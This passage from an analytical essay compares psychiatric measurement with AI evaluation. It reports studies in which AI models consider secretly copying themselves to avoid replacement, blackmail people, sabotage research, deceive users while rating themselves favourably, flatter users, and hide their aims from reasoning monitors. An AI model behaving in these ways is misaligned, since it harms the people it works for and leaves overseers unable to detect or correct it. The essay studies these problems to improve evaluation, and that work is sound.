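One of their examples concerns a model that its company is about to replace. In a questionnaire, the model reads about the replacement and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent in the same position might instead receive a workspace containing lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email about tomorrow's update. It would have to notice that the email mattered and think of copying itself without any suggestion to do so. It would also act over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results,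 while answering a questionnaire usually means making a single choice from a short list.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. They call this evidence preliminary. It shows that agents and chat models behave differently, but answers to a questionnaire could still have some predictive value. The questionnaire might make every model look too safe and still rank them correctly.

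*AgentHabit* (2026) tested whether models can describe their own behaviour. It asked 14 models about 23 aspects of their behaviour and compared their answers with what they did in everyday agent tasks. One question was how the assistant responds when it can't satisfy all of a user's constraints. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The models' answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

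Much of what models get right about their own behaviour may not be self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models' answers about themselves predicted their own behaviour with a score of 0.24 (higher is better). Their answers about capable AI agents in general did just as well, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves did better, at 0.35. This is as if a psychiatrist could predict a patient's mood better by asking other patients about their moods than by asking the patient. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

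The models' answers were also biased in their own favour. Their estimates for harmful behaviours were lower when a question was about the model itself than when it was about a generic agent.

The success of self-report in psychiatry is therefore a poor reason to trust it in AI, but that doesn't mean developers should replace tests with logs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want structured tests in which agents have real opportunities to misbehave. They also want evidence that a test works, for instance that it catches models deliberately trained to have the fault in question. Personality researchers similarly check that people who score high on extraversion are in fact more outgoing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think questionnaires might still be valid for some narrow risks in ordinary chat.

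### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning gives researchers a kind of evidence they can't get from patients. Williams and colleagues' graders read this reasoning when they looked for deception and other misaligned behaviour. When the researchers replayed WildChat conversations and hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for these behaviours rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

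Sheahan and Carroll found a similar change with more models, from 3.6× to 4.0×. Forecast errors grew most for concealed uncertainty, roughly tripling. This makes sense, because a confident answer may contain no sign of the doubts the model expressed in its reasoning.

The small average loss is good news for outside auditors, but it doesn't show that graders can do without the reasoning. If a model left its real intentions out of its reasoning, hiding the reasoning from graders would make no difference. They would miss the same deception in the simulation and in production, so the forecast would look accurate.

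Williams and colleagues think reasoning generally still reveals intent, but warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their aims. There are already some signs of change. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it said the model's reasoning was still legible and informative.

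This also makes it harder to compare a new model with its predecessor. If a grader catches 80% of deception in the old model and 40% in the new one, the measured rate will halve even if both models deceive users equally often.

### What measurement does to people

Supporters of passive sensing hope that people behave much as usual while a device records them. Häusser, Janurek and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep*, tested this by misleading students about what a motion sensor recorded. The students wore a red sensor for one week, supposedly to record their physical activity, and a black one for another week, supposedly to record their sleep. Both sensors recorded both. What the students thought was being measured made no detectable difference to their activity or sleep, whether they wore the sensor on the wrist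 or, in a second study, on the hip.

An earlier meta-analysis found that monitoring made people slightly more active, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But Häusser and colleagues point out that 13 of its 18 results were compatible with no effect, and that two studies with step counters accounted for much of the average effect.

The red and black sensors don't entirely settle the question, because the students wore a device in both weeks and any general effect of wearing one would have been the same each time. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* has a similar limitation. Participants' measured activity stayed stable while they repeatedly answered questions about it, but they could have become more active on the first day and stayed that way.

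More intrusive monitoring seems to change behaviour more. In *Acceptability of an In-home Multimodal Sensor Platform for Parkinson Disease*, some participants changed their behaviour because of the home sensors, and video recording sometimes changed it markedly. Most of the children in *Passive Sensing of Preteens' Smartphone Use* said their phone use had changed a lot during the study, but an earlier study that the paper cites measured an increase of only about 11 minutes a day, so the children may have overestimated the change. The effect of a phone app or a plain wrist sensor is probably small.

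### When a measure becomes a training target

Recording a model's conversations doesn't change its parameters. But if the developer trains the model on those conversations or on a test, the score may improve much more than the behaviour it was supposed to represent, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on thousands of similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well. Examples that showed only the good behaviour reduced misconduct on the tests from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

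But training on the test scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers concluded that such training is risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained this way.

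Training on a different dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, produced the same improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model also did better in an older version of the audit. The tests remained a useful measure because the training data didn't resemble them. So how much to trust a good score depends on how closely the training matched the tests, which outsiders often don't know. A developer's efforts to improve safety don't by themselves make the score suspect.

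Data from ordinary use can lose their value in the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that user ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Similarly, if a developer penalises reasoning that mentions misconduct, the model may learn to stop mentioning the misconduct while continuing it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for exposing reasoning to training in this way, but adds that the safety claims in Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitoring reasoning.

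Fresh traffic has one advantage over a fixed test, because a developer can't train a model on conversations that haven't happened yet. But the grader may stay the same. If the developer also uses it in training, the model could learn to misbehave in ways the grader doesn't recognise, and the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall in both the simulation and production.

Something similar can happen in a clinic when a patient's answers have consequences. A patient who wants to leave hospital has a reason to deny suicidal thoughts, and one who fears losing treatment has a reason to exaggerate symptoms. But a patient's motives distort only that patient's record, while training changes every copy of a model.

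| Point of comparison | Patients | AI models | Does the psychiatric lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal baseline | The patient's own past | The predecessor's record until release | Mostly after release |
| Repeating a situation | Impossible to do exactly | Thousands of identical starts | No, models are easier to study |
| Shared method | Questionnaires predict later questionnaires | One grader labels forecast and outcome | Yes |
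| Self-report | Often predicts better than sensors | Contains little that is specific to the model | No |
| Effect of being recorded | Probably small with simple sensors | None unless the developer trains on the data | Only in part |
| Measure as a target | A risk when answers have consequences | Observed with tests and user ratings | Yes, and the effect reaches every copy |
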